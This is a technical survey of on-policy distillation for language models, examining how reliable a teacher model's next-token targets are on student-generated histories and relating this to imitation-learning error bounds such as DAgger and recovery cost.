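# How reliable a teacher model is on histories it rarely produces: error bounds and measurements in distillation and imitation learning

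## Learning from a teacher on the student's own histories

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers of language models first used it to compress large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student writes the training text itself, and the teacher supplies a target for every token (a word or piece of a word). By 2026, several developers used OPD to produce their released models. The method assumes that the teacher gives good targets on text it did not write and would seldom have written, an assumption that older forms of distillation mostly did not need. Researchers in imitation learning have studied versions of this assumption since 2010, but most measurements on language models date from 2026.

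### Policies, histories and occupancy

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it takes in the history h, which is the prompt and the tokens so far, and returns a probability π(y | h) for every token y in its vocabulary. Many papers call the history a prefix, context or state. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy, and *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes language models this way. If the model calls tools or acts in an environment, the history also contains the replies from those tools or that environment, so later decisions depend on feedback from earlier actions, as *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out.

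A policy that runs by itself reaches some histories often and others almost never. Its occupancy, d(h), is the probability that it arrives at h after the corresponding number of steps. Occupancy builds up one factor at a time. It starts with the probability of the prompt, and each new token multiplies it by the policy's probability for that token:

d(h followed by y) = d(h) × π(y | h).

When an environment replies, the probability of the resulting history also includes the probability of that reply given the preceding history and the action. This factor is the same whichever model is acting, so two models that start from the same prompts differ in occupancy only because their token probabilities differ. These differences multiply across tokens. If a student gives each token in a 100-token passage 1.05 times the probability the teacher gives it, the student will produce that passage about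 130 times as often.

The teacher's support is the set of histories that have appreciable probability under the teacher's own occupancy. "Appreciable" is vague and hard to make precise.

### Two sources of training histories

Teacher-forced distillation trains the student only on histories that the teacher produced. In the simplest version, a developer collects the teacher's responses and fine-tunes the student to predict each token in them. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* describes this as a Monte Carlo approximation to matching the teacher's distribution, since each token is a sample from that distribution. A richer version uses the teacher's full set of probabilities at every step.

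A student trained on the teacher's text must later continue from its own tokens, including its mistakes. *KDRL* (2025) calls this mismatch exposure bias and considers it especially severe for reasoning models, because their responses are long. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the student to a novice chess player who watches a grandmaster make excellent moves from board positions the novice will rarely reach.

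Suppose that at each token the student has a probability of 0.001 of leaving the teacher's usual histories, and that it never returns. The share of rollouts (complete responses sampled from the student) still within those histories after n tokens is 0.999ⁿ, which is 82% after 200 tokens, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. Assuming that the student never returns is pessimistic, because a student that corrects a slip may go back to the kind of text the teacher writes. The probability of leaving may also vary from token to token.

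On-policy distillation removes exposure bias for the student by changing the roll-in, the process that produces the histories at which the teacher is queried. The student writes a response, and the teacher supplies its next-token distribution at each point along it. The student therefore trains on the same kind of histories it meets in use. But the teacher's queries can now fall outside its usual range, whereas under teacher forcing every history came from the teacher's own occupancy. In the drift example, about 37% of queries fall on histories outside that range with rollouts of 1,000 tokens, and about 80% do with rollouts of 5,000 tokens.

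The roll-in can mix student and teacher. Agarwal and colleagues varied λ, the fraction of training batches that the student generates, and tried values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, drew each token from a mixture with weight 0.2 on the teacher's distribution and 0.8 on the student's. A third kind of mixture arises unintentionally in large training systems, which generate text and update the student at the same time, so part of a batch comes from a slightly older student. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call such rollouts stale, and note that they remain stale even when the teacher's scores are new.

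### The objective and the per-token signal

Training needs a measure of how far the student's distribution π_S lies from the teacher's distribution π_T at a given history. Three measures recur in this literature:

- Forward KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is Σ π_T log(π_T / π_S), summed over the vocabulary. It is large where the student gives little probability to a token the teacher favours.
- Reverse KL is Σ π_S log(π_S / π_T). It is large where the student favours a token to which the teacher gives little probability.
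- Total variation is ½ Σ |π_T − π_S|. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest possible disagreement about the probability of any set of tokens.

Suppose a response to the prompt "Compute 6 × 7 + 1" can open in only three ways, each a single token: "6 × 8", "42 + 1" or "43". The student gives these openings probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the teacher gives them 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.68, reverse KL is 1.64 and total variation is 0.50. Reverse KL is larger than forward KL here because the student puts half its probability on "6 × 8", which has a probability of only 0.01 under the teacher.

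Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depends on the task. Most later work on OPD uses reverse KL. A student too small to copy the teacher exactly will, under reverse KL, concentrate on some of the teacher's likely outputs, whereas forward KL pushes it to spread probability over all of them. In the form that Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, give, OPD minimizes

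J = E over h from the student's rollouts of KL( π_S(· | h) ‖ π_T(· | h) ),

and treats the sampled histories as fixed during each update. The last condition matters. A token affects the loss at its own position and also decides which histories come next, and an update that holds the histories fixed ignores the second effect. Gu and colleagues kept it, by crediting each token with the scores of all the tokens after it. They then had to correct for high variance and for a bias towards short or even empty responses. Thinking Machines Lab counts only the immediate token, and reports that taking account of later ones did not improve performance in practice.

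The sum over the vocabulary is expensive, and a cheaper estimate uses only the token y that the student actually wrote. The signal for that token is

r = log π_T(y | h) − log π_S(y | h).

Averaged over the student's choices, −r equals the reverse KL at h. A positive r leads the update to raise the probability of the token, and a negative r leads it to lower the probability. Suppose the student opens with "6 × 8", having added before multiplying, and finishes the sum:

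| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 48 | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.18 |

The signals add up to −3.68. Gan and colleagues observe that this sum is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the whole text to the student's. Here the ratio is 0.025, so the student produces this text about 40 times as often as the teacher would.

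The penalty falls where the mistake happened. The third token, 48, is the wrong answer to the question, but it gets a small positive signal because it follows from "6 × 8 =". Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real rollout, where a 4-billion-parameter student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher, which solves the problem, gave low probability to the tokens that opened the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the text before it.

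### Why the teacher's output carries no warning

A language model turns its internal scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(z) for each token by the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary. Because an exponential is never zero, the teacher gives every token some probability after any history, whether the history is a careful proof, a proof with a false step in its second line, or a page of one repeated word. The output has the same format in each case and includes no measure of how familiar the history is.

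Support in the strict sense, which Song and Zheng define for a single step as the set of actions with positive probability, therefore excludes nothing, so being off the teacher's support has to be a matter of degree. A developer can set a strict boundary by keeping only the teacher's most probable tokens, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a reason not to. The reverse KL would become infinite wherever the student put any probability on a removed token.

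The pass that scores a rollout gives the teacher's probability for every token, and therefore for the history h. The OPD loss at h does not use the history's probability, which by itself is a poor test of whether the history is unusual for the teacher. An ordinary 1,000-token response with a geometric mean probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷. A history could be identified as unusual only by comparing its probability with what is typical for the teacher's own text of that length.

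A teacher can also assign high probability to bad student text. Gu and colleagues found that their students, especially the small ones, sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. They mixed teacher and student sampling to remedy this. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is probable under the teacher. The two claims are compatible, because once a phrase has appeared several times, another repetition may well be the teacher's most probable continuation. The student then matches the teacher, but the text is still worthless. A low reverse KL is therefore only as good a sign as the teacher's distribution at that history, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead after an erroneous student prefix. In that case the training target itself is wrong, and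 the effect on the student's loss is the reliability error.

### Origins and present use

Querying an expert on the learner's own states comes from imitation learning, where the DAgger algorithm of 2011 made it standard. For language models, later work cites two papers as its starting point, MiniLLM by Gu and colleagues and the paper by Agarwal and colleagues on generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). Both appeared as preprints in June 2023 and were published in 2024, MiniLLM at the ICLR conference. The models were small by present standards. MiniLLM used models of 120 million to 13 billion parameters, while Agarwal and colleagues distilled a teacher of about 3 billion parameters into students of 77 to 800 million. The GKD students' gains over their starting point were 2.1 times those of the baseline distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic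 reasoning.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Iwase, Quamar and Komiyama, 2026) names Gemma 2 and Qwen3 as released model families whose training included distillation on the student's own distribution. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the classic case of large models teaching small ones, which took a tenth of the GPU hours of the full four-stage training. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the Qwen team's comparison on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a student scored 55.0% after teacher-forced distillation. Starting from that student, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation (OPD) reached 74.4% in 1,800.

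By 2026 developers were also using the method to merge specialist models. They train separate experts in, say, mathematics, coding and conversation, then distil them all into one student, assigning each prompt to a suitable teacher. *MOPD* (2026) sets out this multi-teacher form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used it with more than ten teachers in place of a whole stage of mixed reinforcement learning. It also replaced the sampled-token signal with the full sum over the vocabulary, because the sampled estimate, though it takes less computation, had high variance and often made training unstable. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into one model.

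When specialists are merged into one student, each specialist often starts from the same base model as the student, so the two are likely to write more similar text than a large teacher and a small student would. Reflection, the developer of Beam, narrowed the gap further. Before OPD, it fine-tuned the student on its two experts' training data and on text sampled from the experts, and during OPD it kept the student from sampling very improbable tokens. The merged student scored between 3.2 points below and 4.9 points above the relevant expert on six coding benchmarks. These results are good evidence that the recipe works as a whole, but they don't show much about how reliable the experts were at any particular history, because a student can do well on average while some of its targets are bad.

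Beam's training used no outside reward during this stage, and Solar Open 2's training objective consisted entirely of the divergence from the teacher. In such a run, no other term in the loss counteracts a bad target from the teacher on an unusual history.

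## What it means for a teacher to be unreliable at a history

Researchers judge a teacher's targets by comparing them with an ideal, by letting the teacher finish the student's solution, or by looking only at the probabilities the teacher and student give. These tests often disagree about the same history, so a claim that a teacher is unreliable there means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

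### Four notions of reliability

The reliability error compares the teacher with an ideal target. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, write q*(· | h) for the distribution the student ought to learn from at history h. They define the error as

ε(h) = | ℓ(π_S(· | h), q*(· | h)) − ℓ(π_S(· | h), π_T(· | h)) |,

where ℓ is a loss such as KL divergence or total variation. The average of ε is one of the two terms in their bound on the cost of training with the teacher's targets. Nobody can compute ε in an ordinary training run, because q* is unavailable. They therefore use the teacher's support as a stand-in, and treat a history as safer the more probable it is under the teacher's own occupancy.

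The definition compares two losses rather than two distributions, so ε can be small even when the teacher is far from q*. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the student gives each a probability of 0.5. The teacher puts all its probability on the wrong token, and q* puts all of its probability on the right one. The student's total variation from each is 0.5, so ε is zero, even though the teacher's target is as wrong as it could be. When ℓ is total variation, ε cannot exceed the distance between the teacher and q*, so a teacher close to q* guarantees a small ε.

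Continuation accuracy is something researchers can measure. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines it as

Λ_T(h) = E over y from π_T(· | h) of r(y),

where y is the completed solution and r(y) is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. To estimate it, an experimenter cuts a student's response at some point, has the teacher write the rest several times, and counts the correct answers. With the 16 continuations per cut used there, the standard error is 0.125 when the true accuracy is one half. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) uses a cheaper test as a filter. The teacher writes one continuation, always taking its most probable token, and the student trains on the teacher's targets only if the answer is right.

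The method needs problems with checkable answers, and it tests the whole continuation at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues caution in *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) that a correct final answer does not guarantee that the intermediate steps or the next-token targets used in distillation are correct.

The teacher's confidence can be measured by its highest next-token probability, or by the entropy −Σ π_T log π_T, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Both can be computed from the teacher's next-token distribution without generating any text. But confidence gives no information about whether the favoured token is a good one. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that high entropy can mean the teacher is spreading probability over several continuations that lead nowhere, or over several good ways to reach the same answer.

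Agreement with the student is also cheap to compute. One measure is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and another is the top-k overlap, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) averages over a response:

overlap(h) = | Top_k(π_T) ∩ Top_k(π_S) | / k.

Agreement between student and teacher does not reveal errors that both models make. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, sorted the tokens of 1,024 mathematics responses by whether the two models gave them similar probabilities and by whether the response ended correctly. The results suggest that agreement carried almost no information about the outcome. Of the tokens on which the models agreed, 26.6% lay in correct responses, against 21.3% of the rest. Tokens on which the models agreed, in responses that failed, made up 67.8% of the total. This share would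 have been about 68% if agreement and failure were unrelated, because the models agreed on 92% of all tokens and 74% of all tokens lay in failed responses.

### Hard cases

Suppose a student solves a geometry problem with coordinates where the teacher would have used similar triangles. The teacher gives the history a low probability, and the models disagree at the tokens that set up the method, even though the student has made no error. Continuation accuracy will usually be high in such cases. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision* it stayed at or above 0.93 along the student's correct responses, although these included ordinary solutions as well as unusual ones. The targets may still do harm by pulling the student back towards the teacher's method. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) replaced a student's tokens with the teacher's where the two disagreed, on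 problems that only the student could solve. Accuracy fell from 31.2% to 18.8%, but this was a drop from five correct responses to three out of 16, a sample far too small to establish whether the teacher's targets do harm.

Long histories that the teacher wrote itself can serve as a control to separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliarity. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. If an experimenter stops every attempt halfway and then lets the teacher resume, 60% will still succeed, because the interruption doesn't change the sampling. Continuation accuracy, averaged over the teacher's own histories, therefore equals standalone accuracy at every length, as long as the sampling settings and the overall length limit stay the same. Zhang and colleagues warn that their experiment lacked this control, so it could not separate the effect of the student's text from the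 effects of length and difficulty. The control's average result is known in advance, and it rules out length alone as the explanation at any length the teacher itself reaches.

For the same reason, teacher support is an imperfect stand-in for reliability. If 40% of the teacher's attempts fail, failed attempts are typical of its text. Near the end of a failed attempt, the history may be well within the teacher's support even though the teacher has almost no chance of answering correctly.

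When the teacher could never solve a problem, its continuation accuracy is low from the prompt onwards, and the student's text is not the cause. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* therefore splits failed responses by the teacher's success rate from the bare prompt. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) tests only this success rate. The teacher attempts each prompt three times, and the student uses the teacher's targets only if at least two attempts succeed. This identifies problems that are too hard for the teacher, but it cannot detect when a particular history misleads a teacher that is able to solve the problem.

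Some states make success impossible for any policy. An agent may have deleted the only copy of a file, or a response may be three tokens from its length limit. Every teacher's continuation accuracy is then zero. No next token makes success more likely than another, so the choice of q* is arbitrary, and the size of ε depends on that choice. *SPOT* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves such positions out of its outcome-based loss, which applies only where at least one of the tokens tried led to a correct answer. These states are probably rare in mathematical text, since a model with tokens to spare can always write that an earlier step was wrong and start again. A teacher's low accuracy at a mathematical history therefore usually means that the teacher does not recover even though recovery is possible.

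A teacher's confidence is least useful when it is high for a wrong answer. *Verify Before You Distill* sampled ten teacher responses to each of 2,400 mathematics prompts and 2,400 code prompts, and tested whether confidence could separate the prompts the teacher usually solved from the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, confidence scored 0.73 in mathematics and 0.51 in code. Among prompts the teacher solved less than half the time, its most confident response was wrong for 61% of mathematics prompts and 84% of code prompts. A randomly chosen response to those prompts would usually have been wrong too, so the separation scores are stronger evidence. Those scores are for confidence in whole responses, and confidence in single tokens might behave differently.

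### When the teacher continues an error

In the earlier example, where the student had to compute 6 × 7 + 1 and wrote "6 × 8 =", both models gave "48" a high probability. A response that ends there is wrong, even though "48" is an excellent target when judged by confidence and agreement.

The teacher's output is right as a prediction of text, since written work that contains a slip usually continues from it, but wrong as a corrective target, because a student that matches it will learn to carry the error through to the answer. Which standard applies depends on what the student is supposed to learn. If it should learn to avoid the slip, the teacher's targets are enough, because training already penalizes the opening "6 × 8", and a student that stops writing it will not reach the later history. The target after "=" then only keeps the arithmetic correct. If the student should learn to recover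 from slips that still happen, the teacher's target is unsuitable because it doesn't favour a token such as "Wait".

A teacher that continues an error may still be able to identify it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* asked the teacher to list the errors in failed responses to problems the teacher could usually solve. A second model with access to the reference answer judged between 73% and 81% of the listed errors to be valid, with no clear decline where continuation accuracy was low. The test did not measure how many errors the teacher missed. Still, the result suggests that part of the problem is how training queries the teacher. Distillation uses the teacher's next-token predictions, and the most probable next token after a mistake is often not a correction.

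### What the ideal target should be

Liao and colleagues leave q* abstract, and there are at least three reasonable ways to define it. It could be the optimal action, meaning the token after which a perfect solver would be most likely to succeed. It could also be the best action this student can follow up, or what the teacher would have written had it detected the error.

The choice matters even in a small example. Suppose a student is adding the whole numbers from 1 to 40 one at a time, has made an early mistake, and has few tokens left. It can keep adding, recheck its work, or switch to the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it tends to misapply. The invented figures below give each model's probability for the next token and the chance of a correct answer after that token.

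| Next token | Student | Teacher | Teacher told of the slip | Success if a perfect solver continues | Success if this student continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "+" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "Wait" | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| "Formula" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The student's total variation from the teacher is 0.20. For the same teacher and history, ε depends on the choice of q*. If q* is the optimal action, "Formula", the student's loss against it is 0.95 and ε is 0.75. ε is 0.55 if q* is the best action for this student, "Wait", and 0.45 if q* is the teacher's distribution when it is told of the slip.

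How sharply q* favours the best token matters as well. Qu and colleagues build a softer target that stays close to the teacher,

q(y | h) ∝ π_T(y | h) exp(γ V(y)),

where V(y) is the student's success rate after token y and γ controls how far success can override the teacher's preferences. With γ = 5, the target gives "+", "Wait" and "Formula" probabilities of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.03, and ε drops to 0.08.

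*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare such targets by how often the student would succeed if it drew its next token from a given distribution and then continued by itself. The paper defines the teacher advantage as the success rate with the teacher's distribution minus the rate with the student's own. In the example, the student succeeds 17% of the time with its own next token and 6% with the teacher's, so the teacher advantage is −11 points. Drawing the token from the softened target gives 33%, and drawing it from the teacher told of the slip gives 40%. The optimal action gives only 10%, which is lower than the student's own 17%. The softened target is much better than the teacher's even though ε is only 0.08, because the student's distribution happens to lie at similar distances from both.

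For choosing what to train on next, the most useful ideal seems to be the action that gives this student the best chance of reaching an answer marked correct. That action changes as the student improves, and estimating it takes many extra responses. Armandpour and colleagues needed roughly 45,000 to 200,000 per question. This ideal also misses any error that the answer checker misses. For example, after "6 × 8 =", the token most certain to earn credit is "43", because it is the right answer to the question, even though it makes the equation false.

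The optimal action is the same for every student, so it is a better fixed standard for comparing teachers, but a student may be unable to use it. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) addresses a related problem by measuring how much probability a teacher gives to tokens that are unlikely under the student, and notes that a target with probability on such tokens can be correct but still hard to imitate.

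The teacher's behaviour after noticing the error is the easiest of the three to approximate, by putting a critique in the teacher's context. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* did this and had the student rewrite its failed solutions given the critique. Three quarters of the way through the rewritten part, the teacher's continuation accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.14 at the same point in the originals. But the critique included the reference answer, which gave the teacher more help than noticing the error would have.

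### Continuation accuracy and the next token

Continuation accuracy is an average over everything the teacher might write next:

Λ_T(h) = Σ π_T(y | h) Λ_T(h followed by y), summed over the vocabulary.

It can therefore be low because every branch is hard, even if the teacher puts most of its probability on the best one. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, give evidence that targets can be useful when the teacher's answers are wrong. They distilled a student on 7,000 problems that its teacher had solved and, separately, on 7,000 that it had failed. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained further on mathematics, the student's average score on six benchmarks rose from 13.0 to 26.4 after training on the solved problems and to 26.7 after training on the failed ones. Yang and colleagues labelled each problem from a single attempt, so the failed set must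 include some that the teacher could often solve. They also tested the teacher from the bare prompt, not from the student's histories. But if wrong answers implied bad targets, the student should have gained much less from the failed problems, and it gained about the same from both sets.

Two studies together suggest that target quality may even be lower where continuation accuracy is higher. Armandpour and colleagues measured the cosine between the update from a teacher's targets and the update that would most increase the student's success. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student on reading-comprehension questions, the weighted average was 0.110 on incorrect responses and 0.046 on correct ones, and the same ordering held for a larger student and a second benchmark. They did not measure continuation accuracy, but *Recovering Reliable Supervision* reports that it was higher on correct responses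 to mathematics problems. A likely reason for the lower cosine on correct responses is that a student on a correct path has little left to fix, so many remaining disagreements are about style, such as "four" against "4". All of these cosines are close to zero, so even on incorrect responses the teacher's targets were only weakly related to success.

High continuation accuracy doesn't prove that the teacher provides a good target either. Li and colleagues took 40 failed responses to ten problems that, in four attempts each, the teacher always solved and the student never did. When the teacher took over at a point of disagreement and wrote to the end, the success rate was 79.7 points higher than when the student tried again from the same point. When the teacher wrote one token and the student wrote the rest, the rate was 1.4 points higher. Such small gains can add up, as replacing about 408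 tokens per response on 200 other problems raised accuracy from 28.4% to 74.5%. But at any one history, the teacher's ability to finish the solution was a poor guide to the value of its next token.

A teacher can also make a poor choice and recover later, which the student may be unable to do. This problem is acute when the teacher has the reference answer in its context, because it can then recover from almost any token. Liu and colleagues therefore had the student continue, without the answer, after each token the teacher proposed. The student's continuations failed at eight of the 279 points they examined, which were points along correct solutions where the teacher's uncertainty was high.

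## Imitation learning bounds and what they assume about the teacher

A single departure from the teacher's choices may barely affect a student's performance or may make it fail the whole task. Researchers in imitation learning first bounded this loss in performance for behaviour cloning, which trains the student on the teacher's own histories, and then for methods that query the teacher on the student's histories. In the classical analysis, querying gives a better guarantee only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes.

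### Behaviour cloning and the first error

Suppose a task consists of H decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost when policy π acts alone. Suppose also that the teacher is deterministic, so it always takes the same action at a given history, and that after behaviour cloning the student disagrees with the teacher at a fraction ε of the histories the teacher produces.

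To bound the damage, imagine running the teacher and the student side by side, from the same start and with the same luck in the environment. Their histories are identical until they first disagree. The first disagreement therefore happens at a history that the teacher reached too, where the training error ε applies. With H steps, the chance that the student departs at all is at most Hε. After departing, it may meet histories that its training never covered and pay the full cost at every remaining step, which adds up to at most H. Hence

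J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + H²ε.

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, took it as the starting point for a better method. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the argument as a sum, for a student that errs with probability ε at every step. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils the H − t + 1 steps from there on, so the expected loss is

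Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᴴ⁻¹.

With ε = 0.001, the sum is 4.9 for H = 100 and 18.8 for H = 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, because a longer task has more chances for an error and more steps left for that error to affect. The growth slows once most runs contain an error, since the loss cannot exceed H.

Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem that comes close to the pessimistic assumption that a student never gets back on track. A model learns to predict each output from the correct previous one, with error rate ε, but must then predict from its own previous output. Over 100 outputs with ε = 0.001, their formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not spread.

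Behaviour cloning never queries the teacher on unfamiliar histories, so its bound needs no assumption about how the teacher behaves on them. Without those queries, the bound has to allow for the worst possible loss there.

### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to show the student what the teacher would do after a slip. It works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the student trains on the teacher's histories and actions.
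2. The student performs the task. Optionally, the teacher takes over a random share β of the decisions, and β shrinks from round to round.
3. For every history that came up, the teacher gives the action it would take there.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and retrains the student on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the student that does best in validation.

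Setting β to zero after the first round often worked best in their experiments. OPD uses the same kind of roll-in and query, but it normally trains on fresh rollouts instead of a growing collection.

The accompanying bound uses a different ε. If the student disagrees with the teacher at a fraction ε of the histories that the student itself produces, then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uHε,

where u is the recovery cost, the most that one deviation from the teacher's action can cost if the teacher acts from then on. This inequality holds for any student, however it learned. DAgger adds a guarantee about training. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of the students satisfies the bound up to a constant, with ε now the lowest error that any single policy available to the student could achieve on all the histories collected. The proof needs a strongly convex loss, and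 the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. For OPD, then, the inequality applies to whatever ε the student ends up with, but the theorem does not ensure that this ε will be small.

In the original experiments, a person taught the student to steer in a kart-racing game, and a near-optimal planning program taught it to play Super Mario Bros. A planner computes each action anew from the current position, so an unusual position should not cause it particular trouble. But a person or a neural network has learned from experience and may do worse in positions unlike those it has encountered.

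### Why the recovery cost is a property of the teacher

The bound follows from an identity called the performance difference lemma. Let Q(h, a) be the expected cost from history h onwards if the next action is a and the teacher makes every later decision. Now consider hybrid runs in which the student makes the first t decisions and the teacher makes the rest. At t = 0 the teacher acts alone, and at t = H the student does. Neighbouring hybrids differ in one decision, at a history the student reached, and adding up the H differences gives

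J(student) − J(teacher) = Σ over t of E[ Q(h, student's action) − Q(h, teacher's action) ],

where the expectation is over the histories that the student reaches at step t. The bracket is zero where the two agree and at most u where they disagree. The student disagrees Hε times per run on average, so the total is at most uHε.

The histories in this formula come from the student, but after one more action the teacher makes all the remaining decisions in Q. The recovery cost u therefore depends on how well the teacher performs from histories that the student's actions create. The teacher's score on its own attempts determines J(teacher) but not u, so two teachers with the same benchmark score can have very different recovery costs for the same student.

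For a problem with a right or wrong final answer, Q(h, y) is one minus the teacher's continuation accuracy after token y, and the recovery cost is the largest drop in continuation accuracy that one token can cause. Suppose the teacher solves a problem in 80% of attempts. Along one student response, its continuation accuracy is 0.80, 0.78, 0.30, 0.30 and finally 0, because the student's answer is wrong. The drops are 0.02, 0.48, 0 and 0.30, which add up to 0.80. Averaged over the student's responses, the sum of the drops equals the teacher's accuracy minus the student's.

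In the example, the formula assigns the large loss to the token that leaves the teacher with no chance of finishing correctly. Later disagreements add nothing, because that chance cannot fall further. A drop can also be negative, if the student picks a better token than the teacher would have. The bound uHε leaves out these gains and counts every disagreement as the maximum loss, including harmless differences of style.

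These formulas extend to teachers that sample their tokens, as language models do. The average total variation distance between the teacher's and student's token distributions then replaces the rate of disagreement, and u must bound the difference in cost between any two tokens.

### Teachers that cannot recover

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates recoverability with two small tasks. In one of them, LOOP, the aim is to spend time in a particular state, and a wrong action can lead to a state that never appears in the teacher's demonstrations. The teacher would step straight back and lose about one step. A behaviour-cloned student has never seen how to return, so it may keep making errors until the end of the episode, a problem that querying the teacher solves.

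In CLIFF, one wrong action puts the student in a state that no policy can leave. The recovery cost is then close to H, and DAgger's bound becomes H²ε, the same as for behaviour cloning. Swamy and colleagues prove that this quadratic growth can actually occur. In an unrecoverable task, an error rate of κ in a single state can produce a loss of order κH², even when the teacher answers every query. To keep the loss linear in H, the student's error rate would have to fall as the task gets longer.

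They also give a sufficient condition for recovery within k steps. Any action followed by k − 1 teacher actions must lead to the same distribution over states as k teacher actions. A language model can never meet this condition literally, because its history keeps every token, including the mistake. But a low recovery cost only requires that the chance of success returns to about what it was before the mistake. A teacher that writes "Wait, that step is wrong" and redoes the step can achieve this with the error still in its context.

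The recoverability assumption may not hold where actions have lasting effects. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that it often fails in risk-sensitive environments, because it requires every suboptimal action to do little damage.

### A task marked right or wrong

When only the final answer counts, the total cost is 0 or 1, so the recovery cost cannot exceed 1. The behaviour-cloning bound shrinks from H²ε to Hε, because a student that departs from the teacher can add at most 1 to the total cost.

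| Training | Histories that define ε | Bound, up to 1 per step | Bound, one final mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher's | H²ε | Hε |
| Querying on the student's histories | Student's | uHε, with u up to H | uHε, with u up to 1 |

For a response of 2,000 tokens, ε = 0.001 means two disagreements on average. If u = 0.01, the student's accuracy is at most 0.02 below the teacher's. If u = 0.5, the bound is 1.0, which is vacuous because accuracy can never fall by more than that. With u = 0.5, a bound of 0.02 would require the student to disagree with the teacher on at most one token in 50,000. The behaviour-cloning bound with ε = 0.001 would be 2, which is also vacuous.

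The two rows of the table use different error rates, so they don't show that querying is better whenever u is below 1. The student's own histories include what happens after its mistakes, where the right response can be harder to learn than the teacher's normal behaviour, so the same student may have a much larger ε on its own histories than on the teacher's.

Another difficulty is that u is a maximum over every history the student can reach. A wrong digit in the final answer can lower the teacher's continuation accuracy from nearly 1 to 0 in a single token, so the maximum is close to 1 for almost any problem of this kind, and the bound is rarely useful. For a deterministic teacher, the lemma shows that the loss is exactly the average number of deviations multiplied by the average drop in the teacher's continuation accuracy per deviation. A value like 0.01 therefore makes more sense as an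 average over the deviations the student actually makes. Researchers can estimate that average from the teacher's continuation accuracy before and after each deviation.

### When the copy is perfect

Bad teacher targets on unfamiliar histories harm performance only while the student's copy of the teacher is imperfect. If the teacher is realizable, a student can match it everywhere, including on the bad targets. An exact copy gives every token the same probability as the teacher does, so it has the same occupancy and never leaves the teacher's support, and targets outside that support don't affect its performance. Both ε and the two bounds are then zero, whatever the recovery cost.

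Nearly every student is imperfect over long responses. A student that disagrees with a deterministic teacher at one token in 20,000 may depart from the teacher's path in up to 10% of its 2,000-token responses. Students depart far more often early in training, and a student that cannot represent the teacher's policy never reaches the limit.

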